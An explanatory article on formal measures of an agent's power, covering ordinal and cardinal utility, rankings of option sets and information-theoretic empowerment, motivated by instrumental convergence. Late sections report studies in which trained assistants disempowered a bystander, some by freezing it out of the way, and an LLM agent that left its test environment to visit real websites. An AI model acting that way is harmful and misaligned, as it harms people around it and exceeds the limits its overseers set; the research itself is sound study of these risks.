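# Formal measures of power for AI agents, and whether they work with ordinal utility

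## Orderings, utility numbers and choice under chance

A formal measure of power assigns a number, or at least a rank, to an agent's ability to reach states of the world or bring about outcomes. An agent is anything that selects actions, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. Economists began comparing the freedom that different menus of options give in the late 1970s, and AI researchers have proposed their own measures since the 2000s. Much of the recent interest comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as gaining power, are useful for most final goals. Proving or testing that claim requires a definition of power.

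Many of these measures use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and then average or add the numbers. An average makes sense only if the gaps between the numbers mean something. But often we know only how an agent ranks outcomes, not how much it prefers one to another.

### From an ordering to numbers

An agent's comparisons of a finite set of outcomes form an ordering if they meet two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if C is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins its account of rational preference with these two conditions.

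Philosophers dispute both completeness and transitivity. In the encyclopedia's example, it is doubtful that a rational person must be able to compare a world in which two more people can read with one in which two more people live to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, in which an agent with circular preferences will pay a small sum to trade its way back to the option it started with, and then pay to do so again.

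Ranking turns any finite ordering into a utility function. Each outcome's utility is the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. Five outcomes A to E, from worst to best without ties, get utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If B and C tie, the utilities are 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. A better outcome always gets a higher utility. By transitivity, its count includes every outcome in the worse one's count, and it also includes the better outcome itself, which the worse one's count does not.

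The numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 can represent an agent's ranking of five outcomes from worst to best, and 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 represent the same ranking equally well. A relabelling that keeps the order is called an increasing transformation, and numbers that convey only the order are called ordinal utilities. An agent choosing among options whose outcomes are certain needs only ordinal utilities, because the best available outcome has the highest number under every increasing transformation.

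### Cardinal utility from preferences over lotteries

Cardinal utilities contain more information than ordinal ones because the differences between them can also be compared. For example, the gap in utility between two outcomes can meaningfully be three times the gap between two others. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to obtain such numbers from an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

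The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok lies between the other two, we offer a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary the probability until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If they are indifferent when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is then 3/4 if we set Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1, or 4 if we set them to 1 and 5. Only the zero and the unit can be chosen freely, so any two cardinal utility functions for the same preferences are related by u′ = a·u + b, with a positive.

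For this to work on every lottery, the agent's preferences must satisfy further axioms besides completeness and transitivity. Continuity guarantees that a point of indifference like the one at 3/4 exists. Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. The proof can follow the holiday example, as it does in the section *Preferences and Utility* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, which uses a slightly different list of axioms. The utility of an outcome is defined as the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery giving the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Each prize in a complicated lottery can then be replaced by its equivalent best-or-worst lottery. This leaves a single lottery between best and worst,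 and its chance of the best outcome is the sum of each prize's probability times its utility, which is the expected utility. An agent who prefers a larger chance of the best outcome therefore ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

People do not always obey the axioms. In a case that goes back to Maurice Allais, many prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When a 66% chance of $2,400 is replaced with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the one with the $2,500 prize, which violates the independence axiom.

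The theorem derives cardinal utility from an ordering of all the lotteries over outcomes, which contains far more information than an ordering of the outcomes alone. The 2023 edition of *Foundations of Computational Agents* remarks that an ordinal preference that follows the axioms is a cardinal one, which is true because the preference in question already covers lotteries. An agent whose utility function comes only from ranking A to E has not ordered the lotteries.

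### Where the ordering runs out

An example of what is then missing comes from a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an online essay about how to quantify pushing the world towards preferred outcomes. An agent ranks five outcomes, from worst to best, as A, B, C, D and E. It must choose between a lottery with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and one with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Here are two sets of utilities that fit the ordering, with the expected utility of each lottery.

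| Utilities of A, B, C, D, E | 30% B, 70% D | 40% A, 60% E |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 0, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8.4 | 6 |

An agent with the upper row of numbers gambles on E, and an agent with the lower row takes the lottery over B and D, even though both rank the outcomes identically. Using ranks from 1 to 5 as the utilities gives both lotteries an expected utility of 3.4, but this tie comes from the arbitrary decision to space the ranks evenly, not from anything about the agent.

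Three outcomes are enough to produce the same conflict. Meir (2016), in *Random Tie-breaking with Stochastic Dominance*, compares getting the middle outcome for certain with a fair draw between the best and the worst. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 1, the draw is better, with an expected utility of 2.5 against 2. If the middle utility is 3 instead, the certain outcome is better, at 3 against 2.5.

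The commenter goes too far in concluding that only a numerical measure of how much better one outcome is than another can settle the choice between the five-outcome lotteries. At least two rules can settle it using only the ordering. One compares the worst possible results and picks the lottery between B and D, whose worst result is B. The other compares medians and picks the gamble, whose median is E. But each rule adds an assumption about how to treat chance, and the ordering gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

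### Stochastic dominance

Some pairs of lotteries can be ranked without any extra assumption. For any outcome x, let G(x) be the probability that a lottery yields something at least as good as x. One lottery stochastically dominates another if its G is at least as high at every x. If outcomes improve from A to E, a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of E dominates a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E, because its G is at least as high at each of the five outcomes.

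The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states the theorem that, for a finite, completely ordered set of outcomes, one lottery dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits the ordering.

The reason is a matter of counting steps. Number the outcomes x₁ to xₙ from worst to best and let sₖ be the step in utility from the outcome just below xₖ up to xₖ. The utility of any outcome is u(x₁) plus all the steps up to it. A lottery therefore earns the step sₖ exactly when its result is at least as good as xₖ, which happens with probability G(xₖ):

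expected utility = u(x₁) + s₂·G(x₂) + … + sₙ·G(xₙ).

Because no step is negative, a lottery whose G is at least as high as another's at every outcome has at least as high an expected utility. Conversely, if its G is lower at some xₖ, the other lottery has the higher expected utility when the step at xₖ is large enough and all the others are tiny. Meir uses the same construction, with small utility differences within each group of outcomes so that the utilities still respect a strict ordering.

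The formula also explains the table. Compared with the gamble on E, the lottery over B and D has a better chance of yielding at least B (100% against 60%), at least C (70% against 60%) and at least D (70% against 60%), but no chance of E, against 60% for the gamble. Its advantage in expected utility is therefore 0.4 times the step up to B, plus 0.1 times each of the steps up to C and D, minus 0.6 times the step up to E. Neither lottery dominates, so the sizes of the steps determine which has the higher expected utility.

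Economists rely on the theorem when they can observe only rankings. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (Heo, Manjunath and Alva, 2024) considers a planner who hands out indivisible objects by lottery and knows how each person ranks the objects, without ties, but not how strong anyone's preferences are. The planner can be certain that a person prefers one lottery to another only if the first dominates the second. The paper's result holds even if people do not maximise expected utility, as long as their preferences respect dominance.

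Dominance achieves this robustness by leaving many pairs of lotteries unranked, so it is only a partial order. It can also be harder to check when the outcomes themselves are only partially ordered, because comparing G at every outcome may not be enough. Suppose that an agent cannot compare P with Q, but ranks T above both and Z below both. A fair draw between T and Z gives at least as high a G at every outcome as a fair draw between P and Q. Yet an agent who cares only about avoiding Z prefers the draw between P and Q. This cannot happen when the outcomes are completely ordered, so comparing G is then always enough.

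### Acting over time

AI researchers usually study agents that act repeatedly, and their standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. A policy assigns an action to each state.

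A robot at an entrance can walk into room C or into a hall with two passages. The left passage leads to room B with probability 30% and to room D with 70%. The right passage leads to room A with probability 40% and to room E with 60%. Once in a room, the robot stays there. Two choices at the entrance and two in the hall make four policies. A state is reachable if some policy leads to it with positive probability. From the entrance the robot can reach the hall and all five rooms, from the hall it can reach every room except C, and from room C it can reach only room C.

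A reward function gives each state a number, which the robot earns at every step it spends there. Planners usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. A room with reward r that the robot enters at step t and never leaves contributes γᵗ·r/(1 − γ).

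Suppose each room's reward is its utility in the table, the entrance and the hall earn 0, and γ is 0.9. With the upper row, walking straight into C is worth 18 and the best route through the hall, by the right passage, is worth 48.6. With the lower row, C is worth 72 and the best route through the hall, now by the left passage, is worth about 68. The robot with the upper row's utilities therefore heads for the hall and the robot with the lower row's heads for room C, although both rank every state the same way.

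Time alone can cause such a split. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 can have C now or D one step later. With the utilities in the upper row, it prefers to wait, since 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 is more than 2, but with those in the lower row it prefers C, since 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 is less than 8. Whether the agent should wait depends on how much it gains by waiting, and an ordering of states does not fix the size of that gain. An ordering of whole histories would determine this choice, but not choices between lotteries over histories.

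### What "power" can mean, and how to test a measure

Writers use the word "power" for at least three quantities, which differ widely in the robot example. One is the range of outcomes open to an agent, which depends on where it is and what it can do. From the hall, the robot could end up in any of four rooms, but from room C it could end up in only one. Counting reachable rooms doesn't require a utility function, but the count ignores that the robot in the hall cannot be sure of reaching any particular room.

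An agent's average ability to meet goals can depend on the utility numbers as well as on how each goal orders the outcomes. This measure averages how well the agent could do on each goal in a collection of possible goals. Suppose there are two goals and no discounting. The first has the utilities in the upper row of the table, and the second gives room C 10 and every other room 0. The hall then averages 3 (from 6 and 0), and room C averages 6 (from 2 and 10). If the second goal gives room C 1 instead of 10, the hall still averages 3 but room C drops to 1.5. The comparison reverses, although neither goal's ordering has changed.

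Cardinal utility does not provide a common scale for different goals. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the unit of a utility function free, so dividing the function by ten does not change the preferences it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes similarly that two people with identical preferences, even over all lotteries, may still feel very differently about the outcomes, and that their utilities have no common scale without further assumptions. An average over goals therefore needs a rule for scaling each goal's utilities relative to the others.

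The options an agent had are also distinct from how good an outcome it achieved. If two robots take the right passage and one ends up in E and the other in A, they had the same options but got different results. Measures of achievement belong with the study of optimisation, which one commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes as the movement of a state up an ordering.

Any of these measures is ordinal if its comparisons stay the same whenever we replace each utility function in it with an increasing transformation of that function, even if we use a different transformation for each goal. The numbers may change, as long as a comparison such as "the hall gives more power than room C" still holds. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* applies a milder standard, calling a definition "very questionable" if it changes when someone multiplies utilities by a positive number or adds a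 constant. The expected utility of a single agent meets the milder standard but fails the ordinal test, as the table above shows. A measure can also pass the ordinal test by leaving some pairs unranked, as stochastic dominance does, so it matters how many pairs it still ranks.

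## Ranking sets of options by the choice they give, 1979–1998

Economists traditionally judged a social arrangement by how well it satisfied people's preferences. By the 1990s, a growing number thought that the set of opportunities open to each person mattered instead (Sugden, *The Metric of Opportunity*, 1998). Judging arrangements this way requires a method for ranking sets of options, or menus, from which a person will later pick exactly one.

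The simplest ranking, known as indirect utility, compares only the best option in each set. It is ordinal because it needs only an ordering of the options. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. Indirect utility ranks a society in which she can only become a civil engineer equally with one in which she can choose that job from a broad range.

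This is reasonable if Jill's preferences are fixed and only the job she ends up with matters. Some economists valued the other occupations because her preferences might change before she chose. Others thought having a choice was valuable in itself. In *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, Suppes argued that it is often reasonable to maximise later freedom of choice rather than current expected utility, because he doubted that any utility function could take account of everything, including the value of that freedom.

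### Preparing for unknown tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who ranks menus now and picks an option later. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies two further axioms:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding some options to a menu brings no gain, adding them after the menu has grown brings no gain either.

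Such a person may prefer the union of two menus to either menu alone. Indirect utility rules this out, because the best option in the union is already in one of them.

Kreps proved that, with finitely many options, a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when it can be written as a sum over possible future tastes. There must be a finite list of tastes and a utility U(x, s) for each option x under each taste s, such that the person ranks menus by

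V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), with each maximum taken over the options x in A.

Under each possible taste, the person will pick the best option on the menu, and the menu's value is the sum of the utilities of these picks. The utilities already include any weighting by the probabilities of the tastes.

Foster's example of Kamala, a film fan, can illustrate the sum. On some nights she wants dance scenes and dislikes fights, and on others it is the other way round. Her utilities for three films are as follows.

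| Film | Dance mood | Fight mood |
|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | −5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −3 | 3 |

Each film alone is worth 0. The menu {W, Z} is worth 5 + 3 = 8, because she can watch W in one mood and Z in the other. By the same reasoning, {W, Y} is worth 5 and {Y, Z} is worth 3.

The ranking of menus does not determine the parts of the sum. If we write the term for the fight mood as a probability times a utility, we can halve the probability and double the utility without changing the term. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that representations of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs about how likely each taste is.

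Even the list of tastes is not unique. Suppose someone ranks all menus drawn from three options by size. One list that fits has three tastes, each giving a different option a utility of 1 and the other two 0. Menus of one, two and three options are then worth 1, 2 and 3. Another list contains all six strict orderings of the options, with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the best, middle and worst. The menus are then worth 12, 16 and 18, so the ranking is the same even though the possible tastes are quite different.

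Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) made the set of future preferences essentially unique by letting menus contain lotteries. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the extra precision comes from information about how the person chooses when outcomes depend on chance.

Part of Kreps's result depends only on how the options are ordered under each taste, so changing the utility numbers without changing their order cannot affect it. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, restated this part for pairs of menus in which one contains the other. Adding an option improves a menu exactly when, under at least one taste, the option is strictly better than everything already there.

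When neither menu contains the other, their ranking can depend on the sizes of the utilities. Kamala's menu {W, Y} beats {Y, Z} 5 to 3. If we raise the utility of Z in the fight mood from 3 to 13, she still orders the films the same way in each mood, but {Y, Z} now wins 13 to 5. A ranking that adds utilities across tastes therefore fails the ordinal test.

Kenneth Arrow accepted this dependence in 1995. He assumed that a person's possible utility functions and their probabilities are known, and measured a menu by the expected utility of the option the person would pick. According to Foster, Arrow held that a concept of freedom has operational meaning only if it ranks every pair of menus. Arrow's measure does this, but it requires utilities under different tastes to share a common scale.

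### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set preferences aside and looked for a ranking that reflects the value of choice itself. They considered transitive rankings of finite sets that satisfy three axioms:

- All sets with a single option tie, because none of them offers a choice.
- A set of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
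- Two sets compare in the same way before and after we add the same new option to both.

Only one ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks sets by the number of options they contain.

To see why, we can start with {a} and {b}, which tie. Adding the same new options to both preserves the tie, so {a, c} ties with {b, c}, and any two sets tie if they differ only in that one has a where the other has b. The same holds for every other pair of options. We can turn any set into any other set of the same size by swapping one option at a time, for example from {a, b} to {c, b} to {c, d}. Each swap leaves the amount of freedom unchanged, so by transitivity all sets of the same size tie.

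Next, {a, b} ranks above {a}. Adding the same options to both sets shows that a set always becomes better when it gains an option. Any three options from a set of five tie with a set of three, and the full five rank above those three, so the set of five ranks above the set of three.

Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle", although they find each axiom plausible. Foster weakened the axioms to test which one is responsible for the result. If adding a second option to a single one only has to make the set no worse, just one more ranking is possible, in which all sets tie. Suppose we also weaken the third axiom, so that a set at least as good as another only has to stay so when both gain the same option. The ranking must then count options up to some maximum and ignore any beyond it. Since all these rankings still depend only on the number of options, Foster concludes that the tie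 between single options is what leads to the theorem. In his view, the theorem shows how little we can do without information about the quality of the options.

### The blue train and the red train

A traveller who can take a blue train or a car seems to have more choice than one who can take a blue train or an otherwise identical red one. Counting ranks them equally because each has two options. The axioms imply the same result, because {red train} ties with {car} and adding the blue train to both sets must leave them tied.

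One remedy is to measure how different the options are, but an ordering of them does not contain that information. Jones and Sugden's *Evaluating choice* (1982) had already used orderings instead, considering all those that a reasonable person in the traveller's position might have. An option is significant in a set if at least one of these orderings places it strictly above everything else in the set. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. If every reasonable person is indifferent between the trains, the red one adds nothing to a set that contains the blue one.

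These two principles conflict with the rule that all single-option sets tie, which Jones and Sugden had also proposed, eight years before Pattanaik and Xu. Suppose that every reasonable person prefers x to y. Then {x, y} ranks above {y}, because x is significant in {x, y}. But {y} ties with {x}, because each contains one option, and {x} ties with {x, y}, because y is not significant in {x, y}. By transitivity, {x, y} would rank above itself.

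In *On Preference and Freedom*, Pattanaik and Xu (1998) also used the orderings a reasonable person might have. One of the rules they studied counts only the options that are best in their set under at least one of these orderings.

Suppose there are four ways to travel: a blue train, a slightly slower red train, a bus that is slower still, and a car. Reasonable people have one of two orderings, from best to worst:

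- blue train, red train, car, bus
- car, blue train, red train, bus

The set {blue train, red train, bus} has three options and {blue train, car} has two, so the plain count ranks the first set higher. The restricted count ranks the second set higher. It is 1 for the first set, where the blue train is best under both orderings, and 2 for the second, where each option is best under one of the orderings.

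The restricted count is ordinal, since it depends only on which options come first in each ordering. But it depends heavily on which orderings we call reasonable. If all strict orderings are reasonable, every option is best under one of them, so the restricted count equals the plain count. If only one strict ordering is reasonable, every set has a count of 1. The rule also counts exact duplicates separately. If the trains differ only in colour and every ordering ranks them equal, both are best whenever one is, so both count. The rule avoids counting both trains in the example because the red one is slightly slower.

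Adding an option can lower the restricted count. If we add an express train that is best under both orderings to {blue train, car}, the count falls from 2 to 1. This might be defensible if we care about how much thought a choice requires, since a clearly superior option makes the choice easy. But a measure of what the traveller can achieve should rise, because the express train is better than both existing options.

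### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen objected to ranking all single-option sets equally. In his example, someone wants to walk home from the office. In one case they may only walk normally, and in the other they may only hop on one leg. Sen thought it absurd to say that the person has as much effective freedom when forced to hop. In his view, freedom depends on how good the options are, which we cannot judge without preferences.

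The objection also applies to the axiom that two options always give more freedom than one. A person who would never choose to hop gains nothing from being allowed to. Nehring and Puppe point out more generally that if every added option is a strict improvement, the person cannot have firm preferences between options. A firm preference for walking over hopping makes hopping worthless whenever walking is available.

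The restricted count does not answer Sen's objection, because {walk} and {hop} both count as 1. It also fails on another of his examples, which Foster discusses. One set contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and the other contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Everyone prefers every option in the first set to every option in the second, but people may disagree about the order within each set. If every order within a set is reasonable, both the plain count and the restricted count are 3 for each set.

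Pattanaik and Xu studied a second rule that does better. Before counting, it removes any option that is worse than something in the other set under every reasonable ordering. The good set then wins by 3 to 0, and walking beats hopping by 1 to 0. Adding the express train also becomes an improvement, because the blue train and the car are both worse than it.

But the rule's ties are not transitive. In the travel example, the red train on its own ties with the car, and the car ties with the blue train, because reasonable people disagree about which is better in each pair. Yet the blue train beats the red train by 1 to 0. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* finds a similar difficulty in Sen's suggestion that preferences should supplement a criterion of freedom. The combined ranking is transitive only if the person's preferences already agree with that criterion.

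In 1991 Sen proposed a way to combine number and quality when there is only one ordering. Set A ranks at least as high as set B if we can pair each option in B with its own option in A that is at least as good. This is stochastic dominance with counts in place of probabilities: for every option x, A must contain at least as many options as B that are as good as x or better. The rule is ordinal but leaves some pairs of sets unranked. Foster puts the share at about 15% of all comparisons when there are five strictly ordered options.

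### Agreement across orderings

*Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster 2010, dating from 1993) also ranks sets by several orderings, but without counting anything. One set ranks at least as high as another if its best option is at least as good under every possible ordering. The best option may differ between orderings. Kamala's menu {W, Z} ranks above {W, Y} because its best option is equally good in the dance mood and better in the fight mood. In the travel example, {blue train, car} ranks above {blue train, red train, bus}.

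This ranking is ordinal and transitive, gives identical trains no extra weight, and ranks walking above hopping. If only one ordering is possible, it coincides with indirect utility. If all orderings are possible, one set ranks at least as high as another only when it contains all of the other's options. Between these extremes, the ranking can leave many pairs unranked. For example, it cannot compare {W, Y} with {Y, Z}, the pair whose ranking depended on Kamala's utility numbers.

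To complete the ranking, Foster also proposed counting every option, available or not, that a set can match or beat under every ordering. {blue train, car} scores 4, because it can match or beat all four ways to travel, and {blue train, red train, bus} scores 3. The count requires no utility numbers, but it depends on the list of options we start from. The blue train alone scores 3 (itself, the red train and the bus), while the car alone scores 2 (itself and the bus). If we delete the red train from the list, the two tie at 2, so near-duplicates can still affect the result even when nobody can choose them.

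All these rankings assume that people get the option they choose. Foster cites Walter Bossert's criticism that Pattanaik and Xu do not allow for even a slight chance of ending up with an unwanted option. If the option were picked at random, adding a poor one could make a menu worse, and comparing menus by their average utility would require cardinal utilities. When the options are lotteries and none dominates the others, even indirect utility requires more than an ordering of outcomes.

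## Two measures in bits: empowerment (2005) and optimisation power (2008)

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of control that allows for uncertain results. A robot often cannot be sure what its action will do, whereas a person who picks an option from a menu gets that option. They wanted a general-purpose utility function, so that designers of robots and simulated animals would not have to write a new one for each task. They noticed that sugar helps a bacterium, rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person by increasing what each can do.

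Klyubin and colleagues measured this with information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noisy channels. Counting the agent's available actions wouldn't capture it, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

### Actions as messages

In the 2005 empowerment paper, the message is a sequence of n actions, and the agent receives it through its own sensors n steps later. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the later sensor reading can contain about the actions.

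To calculate it, we need the probability of each later state S after each action sequence A, assuming for now that the sensors show the whole state. We then suppose that the agent picks its actions at random, with probabilities that we can vary. Our uncertainty about the later state is its entropy:

H(S) = −Σ p(s)·log₂ p(s), summed over all states s.

The entropy is 0 if one state is certain and log₂ N if N states are equally likely. Learning which actions the agent took removes some of this uncertainty. The average amount that remains is H(S|A), so the actions tell us H(S) − H(S|A) bits about the later state. Empowerment is the highest value this difference can take:

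empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S|A)], over all probabilities of picking each action sequence.

The random choice is only a device for calculating the maximum. Empowerment describes what the agent could do, whatever it actually does.

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so H(S|A) is 0 and empowerment is the maximum of H(S). H(S) is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by choosing one action sequence for each state and picking among these sequences with equal probability. Empowerment is then the log of the number of reachable states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) prove this in their survey *Empowerment*, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) repeats the result with a short proof.

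Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), illustrates the result with an agent on an infinite grid. At each step the agent can move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits.

### A door that sticks

Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose a robot faces a closed door. If the robot waits, the door stays closed, and if it pushes, the door opens half the time. If it pushes with probability q, the door opens with probability q/2. The outcome of a push is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit, and the outcome of waiting is certain, so H(S|A) is q bits.

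If q is 1/2, the door opens a quarter of the time. H(S) is then 0.811 bits, and the difference is 0.311 bits. If q is 2/5, H(S) is 0.722 bits and the difference is 0.322 bits. No other value of q gives a larger difference, so the robot's empowerment is about 0.32 bits. It would be 1 bit if pushing always worked and 0 if pushing never did.

With more actions and states, researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all action sequences equally likely, then repeatedly raises the probability of those whose results differ most from the average result, until the estimated maximum barely changes.

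Empowerment also handles the robot in the hall from the first section better than a count of reachable rooms does. The robot can reach four rooms, but it can only choose between two passages, one to B or D and the other to A or E, so its empowerment is 1 bit. At the entrance it can also walk into room C, so over two steps it has three distinguishable choices and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

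### Influence that nobody wants

Empowerment is defined without a utility function or an ordering, so it passes the ordinal test trivially. In a deterministic world, it ranks states by the number of options they offer, as Pattanaik and Xu's rule ranks menus, and it faces the same objections. Someone who can only walk home and someone who can only hop home both have an empowerment of 0 bits. If the traveller can see colours, a choice between a blue train and an otherwise identical red one gives 1 bit, the same as a choice between a train and a car.

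Empowerment depends on what the agent's sensors detect. Klyubin and colleagues added a pushable box to their grid. When the sensors reported the positions of both agent and box, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. When they reported only the agent's position, it stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. Someone therefore has to choose which differences between states count, though they don't have to rank the states from better to worse.

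Klyubin and colleagues accepted that empowerment might reward useless abilities. They imagined an animal that lives in total darkness and for which eyes are a burden. If evolution favoured empowerment, the animal would lose its eyes. But if it could produce a flash of light that it could see, it would keep both its eyes and the ability to flash, even if the flash was useless. Salge and colleagues point out that, as a result, an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek a goal its designers want if reaching that goal leaves it with few options.

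Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how far empowerment can depart from the ability to attain goals. In their example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to reach it. A robot chooses between two settings:

- The person can flip one of seven switches at each step, or none, but cannot reach any of the goals. Eight choices at each of three steps give 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
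- The switches are frozen, but the person can move to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or to none of them. This gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the switches, even though the person can then get nothing they might want. It makes the same choice if we count only final states, as in the original definition, instead of whole histories, because the switches then give 6 bits and the alternative gives 2.32. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

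Empowerment also ignores whether the agent knows what its actions do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals. A person who pursues either goal attains it 90% of the time and attains neither the rest of the time. If there is one button for each goal, the capacity is 0.9 bits. Swapping the wires behind the buttons leaves the capacity unchanged, because the results still distinguish the buttons equally well. But a person who doesn't know about the swap, and keeps pressing the button that used to work for the goal they want, never attains it.

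These examples are extreme by design, so the authors also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the agent had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the agent's average chance of attaining its goal. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rankings therefore differed considerably even without the useless switches and swapped wires of the earlier examples. The paper also proves an inequality between empowerment and a measure based on attainable goals.

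### Assistants and bystanders

Maximising over all possible ways of acting often takes too much computation, so several recent studies instead calculate how much information actions carry when the agent follows a particular policy. They call the result effective empowerment. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has an effective empowerment of 0 there, even if a hundred other actions were available.

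*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to study side effects of AI assistance. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with boxes that can block the way. The assistant is trained by trial and error, either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to help with the goal it infers the user has. The paper then compares the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acts at random.

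The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than the random assistant did.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to help with the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
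| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes harmed the bystander because it ended up standing on the bystander's goal. In another, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

The last row shows how much the training objective mattered. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal froze the bystander to keep it out of the way. The assistant trained on the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because the empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

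The program that generated the layouts boxed in the user at the start and kept the other boxes off the bystander's path, so the percentages do not estimate how often assistants would disempower bystanders elsewhere. The estimate of empowerment is also crude. It varies only an agent's first action, has everyone move at random afterwards, and records where the agent is after three steps, so it may barely capture an ability that requires a plan of several steps.

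The researchers also tried training an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts in which an assistant trained to maximise only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Two people's empowerment can be measured in the same unit, bits, whereas their cardinal utilities have no common unit. Someone must still decide whether a bit for one person matters as much as a bit for the other.

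### Language-model agents

Empowerment could be a way to evaluate AI agents without writing a test for every task. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried this with agents that use a language model to choose their actions. They expected empowerment to track average success across many goals. An earlier theoretical result supports this if rewards are spread uniformly over states, meaning that no state is more likely than another to be a goal.

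Text makes empowerment hard to estimate, because many different sentences can describe the same state. The researchers trained neural networks to score how likely a later observation was given the current one, with and without the agent's action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action carries about the later observation. In a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94.

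In both games, agents that scored higher on empowerment generally earned more reward. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

The results were more mixed on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, where the researchers compared agents built on four models. On three kinds of site, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks required reasoning about prices more than finding the right page. The correlation across all the sites pooled together was 0.39.

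Some failures resembled the useless switches. An agent based on Qwen2.5 did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40% of its attempts it visited real websites outside the test. In a customer-service test where all the agents failed at least 93% of the time, the weakest model had the highest empowerment. It invented many invalid commands and received many different error messages in return.

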